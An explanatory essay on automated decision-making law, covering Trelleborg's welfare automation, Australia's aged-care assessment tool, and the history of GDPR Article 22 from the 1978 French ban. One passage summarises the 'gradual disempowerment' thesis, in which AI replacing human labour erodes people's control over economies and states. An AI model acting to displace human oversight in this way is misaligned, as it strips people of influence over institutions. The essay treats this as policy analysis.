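# How structural concerns about AI become law as individual rights

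## What does it mean to turn a structural concern into an individual right?

Governments and companies use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a place in care. Laws on such decisions, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often grant individual rights. An individual right is a legal claim that one affected person can raise about a decision concerning them, for instance to have a human review the decision or to learn how the system reached it. A structural concern is a worry about how AI changes institutions or the balance of power, beyond harm to any identifiable person. Much of the worry about automation is of this kind, about what happens to a public office, an economy or a democracy when software takes over work that people used to do, even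 if every decision comes out right.

### Two complaints about one office

Around 2017 Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000 people, became the first municipality in the country to let software make decisions in its social services without a human. *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, a 2020 account from the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch, describes the procedure. First-time applicants for financial aid meet a caseworker. After that they have to reapply every month, and a program handles online reapplications. It compares income and expenses with the previous month's, retrieves tax statements and student loan data from a database that draws on seven agencies, and applies fixed rules to approve or reject the application. If the applicant's situation has changed much, the program passes the file to a caseworker. It processed about one reapplication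 in three with no person involved, and a decision that could once take two days arrived in under a minute. Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, reports that the city cut its benefits caseworkers from 11 to 3.

Suppose the program turns down a resident who qualifies. That resident can complain that the office wrongly refused the claim, and the obvious remedy is for somebody to recheck the file and pay. But anyone in Trelleborg, including people who will never apply for aid, could also complain that nobody in the office decides claims any more. That complaint would hold even if every refusal were correct, and paying one applicant would not resolve it.

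Most of the objectors in AlgorithmWatch's account were not applicants. When the town of Kungsbacka brought in the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, and most never came back. They doubted that the automated part was legal, and they feared that a system built to move people into work would miss other things, such as how the children in a family were doing. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated by early 2020. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a union for professionals, spent over a year trying to find out how the Trelleborg program reached its decisions. He got some screenshots and a flow chart, then asked for "meaningful information" under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about the processing of their own data. Vinge was asking as a union economist, not as someone who had been refused a benefit, so he was using an individual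 right to pursue a question about the whole office.

Australia has been having a larger version of the same argument in 2026. Its Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels using what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls a rules-based algorithm. A human assessor visits or telephones, enters the answers and runs the tool, but since 1 November 2025 has had no power to override the classification. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that around 800 people had requested an internal review since that date, and that 24 of the 181 reviews completed by then had changed the decision. While those requests challenged results, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors are for if they cannot change the outcome. An official replied that the assessor's decision is to run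 the algorithm and to confirm that the information in it accurately represents the person.

The health department told the inquiry that, under the old system, people with similar clinical needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. This is a serious defence, and people who object that no person makes the decision any more cannot simply assume that human assessors decided well. But they do not need to show that the tool makes mistakes. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the department's administration of the system unreasonable without testing whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct.

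### Risks without a culprit

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that people usually explain harm from technology by looking for someone who misused it or a part that broke, and so overlook structural risks. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people choose, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to choose badly. Their example is the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, European railways contributed to its outbreak without malfunction or misuse, because interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

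They also offer a way to tell the classes of risk apart, which is to ask whether the danger would fall if one agent, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, behaved differently. If it would stay roughly the same, the risk is structural. They write that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. A more conscientious caseworker in Trelleborg would make no difference to a file that no caseworker opens. A more cautious city manager might have kept the old procedure, but that would not have relieved the pressure on other municipalities. In a 2019 survey, 40% of Swedish municipalities said they planned to automate administrative work.

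Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mainly nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict in mind, though they also mention monopolies, displaced labour and the erosion of privacy. They recommend collective norms and institutions that shift many people's behaviour at once, and do not mention rights for individuals.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take structural thinking much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, states and cultures, for all their failures, mostly produce things that people want. Their answer is partly that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly that the systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, so they have reasons to serve those people reasonably well. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century,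 and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the participation on which these depend. As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for human work and thought, competition pushes firms and offices to hand tasks over to it, because those that hold out lose ground. Institutions that need people less have less incentive to serve them, and strikes and boycotts lose force. A state that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Losses in one area then spread to others, since companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by the machines.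 People might stay comfortable but no longer influence what happens or, in the worse version, struggle to meet basic needs.

The resignations in Kungsbacka show this leverage on a small scale. A town that runs its benefits on sixteen caseworkers has a problem when twelve resign, and it would have less to fear if it needed only three caseworkers and a program. This is still far from the loss of a civilisation, and the larger argument is a forecast with many steps. It is also contested, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a related one. Older Australians, most of whom no longer work, complained about the assessment tool until the Senate voted to restore human override, which suggests that votes carry some weight even when voters have no labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they expect AI to weaken voting too,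 and that today's voters still live in a state that needs workers.

Structural concerns are awkward for law because they lack a defendant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by their properties, describes gradual loss of control as something no single agent causes through a single defining event. A legal claim ordinarily needs both a defendant and something the defendant did.

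### Who bears the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by their causes, while Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, sorts harms by whose interests they set back. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, illustrates all three categories with one example. A biased facial recognition system causes individual harm when it leads to discrimination against a person of colour. When it does this to many people of colour, who may be strangers to one another, the sum of their individual harms is collective harm. The system also causes societal harm, which is different in kind, because it damages the interest everyone has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people whose faces it never scans.

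The classification by cause does not always match the classification by victim. A biased system is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, but it still does societal harm.

Another of Smuha's examples comes close to Trelleborg and puts the complaint that nobody decides any more in legal terms. Public bodies use AI to help allocate welfare or detect tax fraud, and the officials who answer for the decisions may lack the knowledge to judge the system's output. Even when the output is only advice, an official with a backlog has good reason to treat a thorough check as a delay. An applicant harmed by a mistake may be able to challenge it. But the rule of law also suffers when no official can really answer for the legality of what the office does, and even people who never deal with the office have a stake in the rule of law.

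Smuha gives reasons to doubt that individual claims will protect such interests. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the "threshold problem"). People may also consent to a practice because they gain from it, leaving everyone else exposed to the consequences (the "egocentrism problem"). Smuha bases these arguments on incentives, not on a count of cases, and gives the Dutch *Urgenda* litigation, which ended in 2019, as a counter-example. Human rights arguments there helped to secure a court order requiring the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions further. Smuha doubts that this route will work reliably, because courts usually still require harm to an individual, and looks instead to remedies from environmental law that do not.

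### From concern to claim

To turn the complaint that nobody in the office decides any more into an individual right, a legislature has to specify who holds the right, what triggers it and what remedy an authority can order. It can give the right to the applicant, make a refusal the trigger, and require an official to look at the file as the remedy. The complaint then becomes "no human decided my case". This is an example of reframing, which means presenting a structural concern as a wrong done to individuals, so that the law answers it with individual rights. The right leaves out residents who never applied, and it has no effect on the cases of applicants who never invoke it. But it gives refused applicants a reason to act, and the office must keep at least some staff who can review a file.

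Such rights come in three main forms. One is human review, in which a person who can change an automated decision examines it. Australia's assessors do not provide this kind of review because, however much they examine, they cannot change the decision. The best-known related right is Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

Explanation gives the affected person the reasons for a particular result. A related transparency duty requires the deployer (the company or public body that uses the system) to disclose that it uses the system, or how the system works. Disclosure can fall well short of explanation. After a journalist won access to Trelleborg's source code in court, the city handed over 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Vinge told AlgorithmWatch that having the code had changed nothing.

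Contestation is a formal challenge that the affected person brings through an internal review, an appeal or a court. The 800 or so Australian requests are examples.

The Australian response included all of these. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) named human oversight, transparency and review as the essential safeguards. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill, backed by senators, that would restore the assessors' discretion, require transparency in decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since November 2025. The government offered human intervention only in "outlier" cases. Both sides could call their proposal human oversight, but discretion for every assessor changes how the office works whether or not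 anyone complains, while a special route for unusual cases helps a few people and leaves the office as it is.

### Three claims to test

One simple account of these rights combines three claims: people were worried about society, legislators turned that worry into a bill that could pass, and the worry was lost in the process. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true.

One claim is that the rights began as concerns about society. Committee reports, drafts and debates from the time would support this if they show that lawmakers worried about the power of administrations and employers, or about the place of human judgement, before anyone proposed an individual right. A structural purpose that scholars find in a right decades later is much weaker evidence. If the drafters talked from the outset about mistaken or unfair decisions on particular people, they did not turn a structural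 concern into an individual right.

Another claim is that the individual form helped these laws pass. The best evidence would come from pairs of bills on the same problem in the same legislature, one built on individual rights and the other on a system-level duty, meaning an obligation to assess or limit a system's overall effects whether or not anyone complains. The claim would gain support if the rights bill passed, the duty bill failed, and the duty bill's sponsors said they changed the form to win votes. Evidence against it would be that system-level duties pass about as often, or that business lobbies fight hardest against individual claims because these bring lawsuits. Clean pairs are probably scarce, because many statutes contain both forms, bills fail for reasons unrelated to their content, and a proposal that its backers dropped before introducing it may leave no record.

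The last claim is that the original aim is lost when a structural concern becomes an individual right, because separate remedies rarely add up to a change in the system that made them necessary. When they do, the process is called aggregation. Rights that hardly anyone uses would support the claim, as would officials who correct one file without changing the rule behind it. The claim would be weaker if a handful of challenges had forced a deployer to withdraw or rewrite a system. It would also be weaker if deployers had kept people in charge because they expected challenges, but such deployers are hard to find because no case arises.

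Success rates can be misleading. The 24 Australians whose reviews produced a different decision got what they asked for, but the assessors still could not override the tool. A review body could correct every wrong classification in the country without answering Pocock's question. A low success rate, meanwhile, may only mean that most of the decisions were right. System-level duties can also fail, for instance when an agency files an impact assessment that nobody reads. Critics of individual rights therefore need to show that these rights achieve less against a structural problem than the alternatives would have, not just that they achieve little.

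## Did these rights start as concerns about society?

The history of Article 22 of the GDPR offers the best evidence, because its drafts survive from 1976 onwards, along with many of the drafters' reasons. The rule started in France as a limit on courts and public offices, and by 2016 it had become a right held by individuals subject to automated decisions.

### A hunt for the French

In March 1974 *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a French government plan to link public files on individuals through a single identifying number. The headline described it as a hunt for the French. Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, recalls that the project's secrecy had not calmed people's fears. The prime minister forbade departments to connect any more files without permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

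The Commission informatique et libertés (the commission on computing and liberties, 1975) looked for specific cases where computers had already damaged people's freedom, and found few. For example, private agencies offered to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet keep their files on computers. The commission worried more about the future. Public administrations had more than doubled their stock of computers between 1970 and 1974, and the local health insurance funds were expanding their automated files from ten million names to thirty million.

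So the French law did not grow out of a wave of complaints from wronged individuals, but the commission did have individuals in mind. Its mandate covered private life, individual liberties and public liberties, and its report dealt with all three. One chapter set out a right for people to see and contest the information that others held about them. The last chapter, on computing and democracy, covered how citizens could dispute the "truths" that computers produce and take part in controlling how computers are used.

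Senators also mixed the two concerns. Within weeks of the SAFARI story, *Proposition de loi tendant à créer un Directoire et un Tribunal* (Caillavet, 1974) proposed two institutions, a directorate and a tribunal for computing, to protect individual liberties. Caillavet feared that people whose responsibilities the law had not defined would exploit computer output at the expense of those liberties. In October 1977, Communist senators tabled a rival to the government's bill. In the version that the Sénat (the French Senate) printed, they warned that computing could become a weapon for a police state and that scattered data could give a stereotyped and false picture of a person. They suspected the government of caring less about liberties than about giving automated processing an official footing.

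### A ban that nobody had to invoke

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the rule's successive drafts. Under the government's bill of August 1976, automated processing could not be the "sole basis" of a court or administrative decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour. Parliament extended the rule to private decisions, such as those of banks and employers. It also dropped the word "sole" for judges, so under the law of January 1978 a court could not use an automated profile of somebody's personality even to support a ruling. But the law covered only processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality, while the bill had covered any automated processing of information.

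This article imposes a ban and gives nobody an individual right. Its two sentences begin, in English translation, "No judicial decision" and "No governmental or private decision", and they have no exceptions, so a judge could not avoid the ban even with the defendant's consent. The next article did create an individual right, entitling any person to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them. French legislators therefore considered both forms and chose a flat ban for decisions about people's conduct.

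Djeffal takes the senators' reasons from a 1977 Senate committee report by J. Thyraud. The senators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States, which Djeffal connects with the recent argument over software that predicts reoffending. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they admitted that human decisions are fallible. They also feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody has to interpret the law. This last fear resembles the complaint about Trelleborg that nobody in the office decides any more.

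### How the ban became a right

For more than a decade, few countries copied the French rule. Neither the early German data protection laws nor the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty had such a rule. Portugal adopted one in 1991 and Spain in 1992.

In September 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive, a type of law that member states carry out through their own legislation. Its Article 14 closely followed the French wording on administrative and private decisions but dropped the rule on courts. It also placed that wording in a list that opens "The Member States shall grant a data subject the following rights". ("Data subject" is the data protection term for the affected person.) The French ban on such decisions thus became a person's right "not to be subject to" them. Djeffal describes this draft as a general prohibition in the French manner. It did lack exceptions,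 but it was already written as a right.

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's explanation that it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. The Commission feared that "powerful public and private institutions" would judge a person solely by a "data shadow", the profile in the institutions' files, leaving the person unable to influence their decisions. This worry is about the balance of power between institutions and the people they deal with, but within two sentences the Commission reframed it as an interest of the data subject.

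The European Parliament then asked for exceptions, including one for people who had consented. It also wanted people to have a right to be told, and to challenge, "the information and arguments used" in automated processing that went against them. The Commission's amended proposal of October 1992 rejected consent as an exception but accepted others. It gave "every person" a right not to be subjected to a decision "adversely affecting him" based solely on an automatically produced personality profile. It allowed such decisions in connection with a contract when the person got what they had asked for or could defend their point of view, and also when a law authorised the decisions and contained safeguards.

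With this draft the Commission gave a reason that it had not stressed in 1990. It wrote that software gives a result an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". This fear is about the official rather than the applicant, and Bygrave treats it as separate from the fear about loss of influence. The French senators had raised a similar concern about flight from responsibility.

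The right addresses this fear poorly because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an official who defers to the machine still signs the decisions. Bygrave argues that "solely" should include cases where a person formally takes the decision but never actively assesses the machine's result, though courts have since had to work out how much human involvement is enough. The Commission wrote that "human judgement must have its place", and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely because of a computerised psychological test.

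The Commission's lending example, by contrast, suggests that the aim was to protect the applicant. A bank could approve loans on an automated score alone, the Commission explained, but if the score was negative it had to protect the applicant, for instance by waiting until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This distinction would make less sense if the concern were responsibility inside banks, since anyone with that concern would also want to know who answers for approvals.

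Article 15 of the directive, as adopted in 1995, gave "every person" the right not to be subject to a decision that "produces legal effects concerning him or significantly affects him". The right covered only decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The adopted text dropped the word "adversely" from the 1992 text, but it also weakened the safeguards. The 1992 contract exception required arrangements for people to defend their point of view, while the 1995 version mentioned such arrangements only as an example. Djeffal notes a report that member states had disagreed about whether to have a rule.

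The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR kept the right and added consent as an exception. In 2014 the European Parliament came close to restoring the French approach. Under its version, profiling with legal or similarly significant effects "shall not be based solely or predominantly on automated processing" and "shall include human assessment". Deployers would have had to involve a person in every such case, whether or not anyone asked. Djeffal considers this even stricter than the French law, because it also covered decisions that were mainly, but not entirely, automated.

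Negotiators dropped the Parliament's clause. Article 22 of the final 2016 text begins "The data subject shall have the right not to be subject to a decision", and keeps the condition that the decision rests solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged the wording stronger than Article 15's but doubted that it would change much in practice.

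Some countries still use the older form, a ban addressed to institutions. Djeffal found that Morocco and Senegal forbid courts to base rulings on automated profiles, and that Russia's data protection law prohibits solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Europeans could have kept such a ban too.

### Dignity in Europe, efficiency in America

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, instead argues that European law created a right to human involvement to protect the data subject's dignity. American law, in this account, encouraged full automation because Americans valued computers as fair and objective. If Jones is right about Europe, the rule may have been about individuals from the start.

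Jones gives more of the American history in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017). In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published five principles for handling personal records. The committee said, among other things, that no record system should be secret and that people should be able to find out what a system contains and correct it. The foreword to the committee's report presented better records partly as a way to remove ineligible claimants, overpayments and other errors from the welfare rolls, but also called such records a double-edged sword.

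The committee discussed automation at length but left it out of its safeguards because it wanted the same rules for paper files and computers. The line between them was hard to draw, and uniform rules would make it easier to computerise later. Congress followed the committee's recommendations in the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers records held by federal agencies. It had already passed a law on credit reports in 1970, after debates that raised many concerns about the accuracy of automated systems. These laws focused much more on whether records were accurate than on whether a human had read them. They let Americans see and correct certain records about themselves but gave them no general right concerning automated decisions.

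Jones attributes the difference to politics and culture. Americans were more inclined to see computers as a cure for bias, corruption and waste, while Europeans had recently experienced atrocities and were particularly aware of the threat personal information could pose. Both used much the same computers, which is good evidence that the technology itself did not determine the law.

The evidence that European drafters were thinking about dignity is weaker. They came closest to saying so in the first article of the French law. The text that the Sénat printed after the final vote in December 1977 requires computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, private life, or individual or public liberties. But Thyraud's report, as Djeffal summarises it, is mostly about responsibility and the humane character of decisions, and the Commission's explanations are about influence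 and abdication. Bygrave interprets the Commission's comments as concerned with dignity, reasoning that a person's data shadow threatens to displace the actual person. That inference is fair, but Bygrave drew it after the event, so it calls for the same caution as structural purposes that scholars identify later.

### Was anything lost in translation?

The history can be read in two ways. European legislators may have recast a worry about institutions as a wrong to individuals, or the rule may have protected the individual's dignity from the start. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes a recent version of the recasting, in which people grow anxious about power shifting from humans to machines and the emerging response is to assert a new individual right. But Huq also says that machines seem to threaten "important individual interests", so even here the concern about institutions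 is hard to separate from the concern about individuals.

Even if every automated decision were correct, someone could still object that being judged by a machine is demeaning. Bygrave suggests that this insult alone could sometimes count as a significant effect under Article 15. A hearing with a human would probably satisfy that person, and being asked for consent beforehand might too. A resident of Trelleborg who never applies for aid suffers no such insult, but still has a stake in whether any official answers for the city's decisions. Another person's hearing or consent would not settle that.

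By this test, the French ban was more about how institutions behave than about protecting individuals. People could not waive it, and it barred judges from using automated profiles even when they had other grounds for a ruling. The European drafts moved towards protecting the individual, and their exceptions show this more clearly than the word "right" does. Exceptions for consent, and for contracts that give applicants what they asked for, are sensible if the rule is meant to protect the applicant. They make little sense if it is meant to stop institutions from abdicating responsibility, because an institution can do that with its customers' full agreement. Smuha described this as the "egocentrism problem".

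The dignity reading still explains why the French rule was so narrow, which the other reading cannot. Even in 1976 the rule applied only to assessments of human behaviour, and from 1978 only to profiles. That is an odd restriction if lawmakers wanted to keep people in charge of public offices generally, since an office could have automated every calculation that did not involve assessing a person. Article 15 had the same problem. Bygrave was unsure whether it covered a pension decision based only on income and assets, though there were solid grounds for saying that it did. Much of what Trelleborg's program does is arithmetic of this kind.

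Other scholars find several purposes. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, discusses motives ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, identified two in the Commission's papers. Affected people can contest a decision only if there is a human on the other side, and deployers need humans to stay in control of their own decisions and answer for them. Lazcoz and de Hert think lawyers usually forget the deployer's side, and they want to treat human intervention less as an individual right and more as part of an organisation's duty to account for what it does.

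The record supports a societal origin for only one of these rights, the right not to be subject to an automated decision. It grew out of a ban whose drafters worried about responsibility inside institutions. The rights to know the logic of a decision and to dispute it were individual from the start. The 1975 commission devoted a chapter to access and contestation, and the 1978 law granted both, long before lawmakers in Brussels reworked the ban. The French worry was also narrower than gradual disempowerment. Senators thought that officials might hide behind computers, but they did not predict a state that no longer needs its people.

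The drafts do not show why the Commission chose the form of a right in 1990. It explained the danger and the interest at stake, but not why a right would work better than a ban, and Djeffal found no justification from the Council for its later changes. This history shows that the form changed, but not that anyone changed it to win votes.

### Does somebody have to invoke it?

Article 22 may still work as a ban, although it is worded as a right. Lawyers agree that it gives the affected person a right, but they have long disagreed about whether it also binds deployers when that person does not invoke it.

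The 1995 directive let countries choose between a right that people could exercise if they wished and a prohibition. Bygrave reports that Norway chose the right and Belgium the prohibition. The GDPR applies directly across the EU, so its rule had to be one or the other. The wording suggests a right, since "the right not to be subject to" something sounds like a claim that a person must make. But the structure of the article points to a prohibition. People can already ask for human intervention when a contract or consent permits automation, and the general rule would add little if it also worked only on request.

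In guidelines first issued in 2017, the EU's data protection regulators interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. Lazcoz and de Hert report that most scholars and district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam agreed, with Luca Tosoni a notable dissenter among the scholars. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union also held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone invoking it. A 2025 proposal would rewrite the article.

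Whether the rule is a right or a prohibition matters a great deal for the structural aim. If it were only a right, a city could let software decide every case in which the applicant did not object, and staff its office for the few who did. Djeffal points out that deployers would also face less risk of enforcement, and that some might break the law in the hope that nobody would complain. Under a prohibition, the deployer needs a person in the process or a valid exception before it makes its first decision. Residents who never apply for aid still have no claim, but the prohibition protects their interest in a staffed and accountable office to some extent, because it applies even when no applicant objects.

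A prohibition also causes more disruption, because it covers automation that few people mind. Jisc, which runs the network that British universities use, objected in *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017) that the regulators' draft would make automated defences against network attacks unlawful. It argued that requiring human mediation would slow the response to attacks and reduce the number that defenders could analyse. A right that people must invoke would cause fewer such problems, because hardly anyone would invoke it against network defences.

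Even as a prohibition, Article 22 has exceptions, which Lazcoz and de Hert say create two different regimes. Under the general rule, a human must take part before the decision takes effect. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, software may decide alone, and a human gets involved only if the affected person asks. A deployer that obtains valid consent from all its customers can therefore run the process without people until somebody objects. Bygrave had already noticed that an objection might achieve little under Article 15, because the deployer had to critically review the criteria behind the decision but did not have to change them.

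Djeffal wants to recover more of the structural aim from the existing wording. Deployers that rely on an exception must adopt suitable measures to protect people's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests", and Djeffal reads this as a duty to build such protection into a system from the start. The measures would depend on the system. Software that selects tax returns for fraud checks, for example, might need independent oversight because explaining its criteria to taxpayers would help some of them evade the checks. Djeffal thinks the quoted phrase could even cover the rights of groups.

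A duty of this kind would look much more like a system-level duty than a claim about one decision. But Djeffal concedes that lawyers have not sufficiently recognised this side of Article 22, and Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, considers the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions "overly narrow and ambiguous" on their own. Even a generous reading cannot easily extend the duty to residents whose data the system never processes, because the wording requires deployers to protect the rights and interests of "the data subject".

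## Why might an individual right pass more easily?

The Commission never explained why it turned a ban into a right, so this section draws four plausible reasons from general research on how laws pass. Each has to explain both why a law passes at all and why it takes the form of a right, and most explain the first better than the second.

### A victim and a culprit

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied international campaigns, argued in 1998 that activists do best with issues that involve bodily harm to vulnerable people, and with issues where a short, clear chain of causes connects the harm to whoever is responsible. According to *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, the culprit in most successful cases is a state, and the wrong usually involves death, torture or discrimination.

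Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) explains part of this pattern. People who want a government to act must first persuade it that somebody caused the problem. A company that knowingly sells a dangerous product can be blamed, but a flood is an accident that no legislature can restrain. Stories that trace a problem to a complex system do poorly in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene.

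Most structural concerns about AI are of this last kind. A campaigner can tell a simpler story instead, in which a program denied a disabled tenant a benefit and the office would not say why. The harm is not bodily, but the story has a victim and a culprit, with only one causal step between them. Journalists can interview the tenant, a committee can hear her evidence, and legislators who want to help her will naturally think of giving her something, such as a right to have somebody review her case.

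That final step is the weak one, because legislators can respond to a victim without creating an individual right. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 that imposed a system-level duty on manufacturers to prove a drug's effectiveness before selling it.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on AI. It draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The one AI-specific remedy that the state had enacted covers AI-made sexual images, where the victim and the offender are obvious. On benefits decisions, the state's plan mentions a risk to the "integrity" of eligibility decisions but identifies no victim or wrongdoer and gives claimants no new way to complain. Stone would have expected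 this contrast, but Gaikwad and colleagues call it only a descriptive pattern, because the agency behind a benefits decision is also easy to identify.

### Law that already exists

Courts have long experience with individual claims. Under the doctrine of standing, American courts generally hear only people who have suffered an injury of their own. Due process requires a government to treat people fairly before it takes away something they are entitled to, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that this meant a hearing before an agency cut off welfare payments. Data protection law has let people see and dispute their records since the 1970s. Someone drafting a right to human review can borrow from existing law, and legislators can guess how judges will apply the result. By contrast, a duty to preserve human judgement in public offices requires drafters to define human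 judgement, say how to measure it and decide who can enforce the duty, and opponents can attack each of these choices.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 shows how much familiar wording can help. An early version would have required businesses to make all their buildings accessible to disabled people within five years, with almost no exceptions unless compliance threatened the company's existence. Senate staff and disability activists then rewrote the bill around phrases from the rules and cases under a 1973 law, such as "undue hardship". They wanted to reassure nervous members of Congress that the bill only extended a law courts already understood.

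But system-level duties can be familiar too. The EU modelled much of its AI Act on product safety law, which has its own tested wording. Existing law can also make a new right look unnecessary. North Carolinians who are refused public assistance can already appeal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court, so a legislator might ask what a right about AI would add. Gaikwad and colleagues answer that people who do not know AI was involved have little reason to bring it up.

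### The power to legislate

The EU can make laws only where its treaties give it the power. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data and empowers the Parliament and the Council to make rules that protect individuals when others process it. No article gives the EU a general power over how member states staff their public offices. For an official in Brussels who worries about disappearing caseworkers, the obvious route is therefore to treat each claimant as a data subject.

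The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, shows how much the choice of legal power can affect who is covered. It rests partly on a power over working conditions, which covers only people in an employment relationship, and partly on Article 16, which also covers the self-employed. A self-employed courier therefore gets information about the platform's algorithms and human review of important decisions. The duties to inform and consult workers or their representatives do not cover that courier, because under EU law they are owed only to workers, so the individual right reaches more people than the collective one.

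Even so, Article 16 does not force legislators to choose individual rights. In the same directive, it also supports system-level duties, including limits on the data that platforms may process and a duty to have people monitor the algorithms. Article 16 also cannot explain the Commission's choice in 1990, because it took effect only in 2009. The Commission based its 1990 proposal on the power to build a single market.

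In North Carolina, the division of powers favoured structural measures over individual rights. The governor could order departments to set up AI oversight teams, and the state's technology rules already required agencies to keep inventories of their systems, but only the legislature could let people sue. By September 2026 the inventories were in effect, and Gaikwad and colleagues had found no AI-specific right to challenge a state decision. One document instructed agencies to notify people affected by AI but stated that it created no enforceable right. Because these measures did not need a vote in the legislature, they are better evidence of what is easy to order than of what is easy to pass.

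### Who pays, and when

A right to human review costs a deployer little until somebody requests a review, whereas an impact assessment costs money before the deployer has made any decisions. A company that expects few requests has less reason to spend money fighting the bill, so its sponsors face weaker opposition.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows a bill to make developers disclose the data they used to train AI systems. Opponents objected that it was technically impractical, that its terms were vague and that it threatened trade secrets. Legislators added exemptions, accepted general ranges in place of more exact figures and limited the bill to generative AI. The final version contained no provisions for enforcement. Opposition weakened this up-front duty, but the case doesn't show whether opponents would have fought an individual right less, because nobody offered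 them one.

Companies might have fought an individual right harder. Such a right costs them some money from the start, since a platform that must answer a courier's request for review within two weeks needs staff who can do it. If people can enforce the right in court, companies also face claims they cannot predict, and American business groups have campaigned for decades to limit lawsuits. A right to request review without a right to sue is cheaper for companies, as in Colorado's 2026 law, which gives consumers human review but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

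Budget concerns can also lead legislators to favor individual rights. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen observed in *The Rise of Eurolegalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that the EU had only about 25,000 staff, a modest budget and power divided among many institutions. Lawmakers in that position tend to create rights that private parties can help enforce through the courts. Rights can also attract politicians who dislike public spending. Disability campaigners won over conservatives in the Reagan administration partly by arguing that rights would help people into work and off welfare.

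This saving mostly disappears when the state itself deploys the AI. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that an existing office can keep an inventory as part of its routine work, while a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and a legal basis. Based on cost alone, one would expect governments to prefer individual rights against companies and paperwork duties for their own departments.

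### Copying, votes and scandals

Perhaps lawmakers simply copy one another, and the form matters less than the other explanations suggest. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which studies official advice to schools, draws on earlier research showing that states imitate peers they respect and borrow standards from outside organisations. A member of North Carolina's AI council described looking for models in other states as asking, "Who else has done this?" Copying can explain why similar rights appear in many places, but not how the first of them arose. It also spreads system-level duties just as well, such as the inventories that reports from Oklahoma and Texas both recommend. For Article 22, the Commission copied much of the French wording but changed the form.

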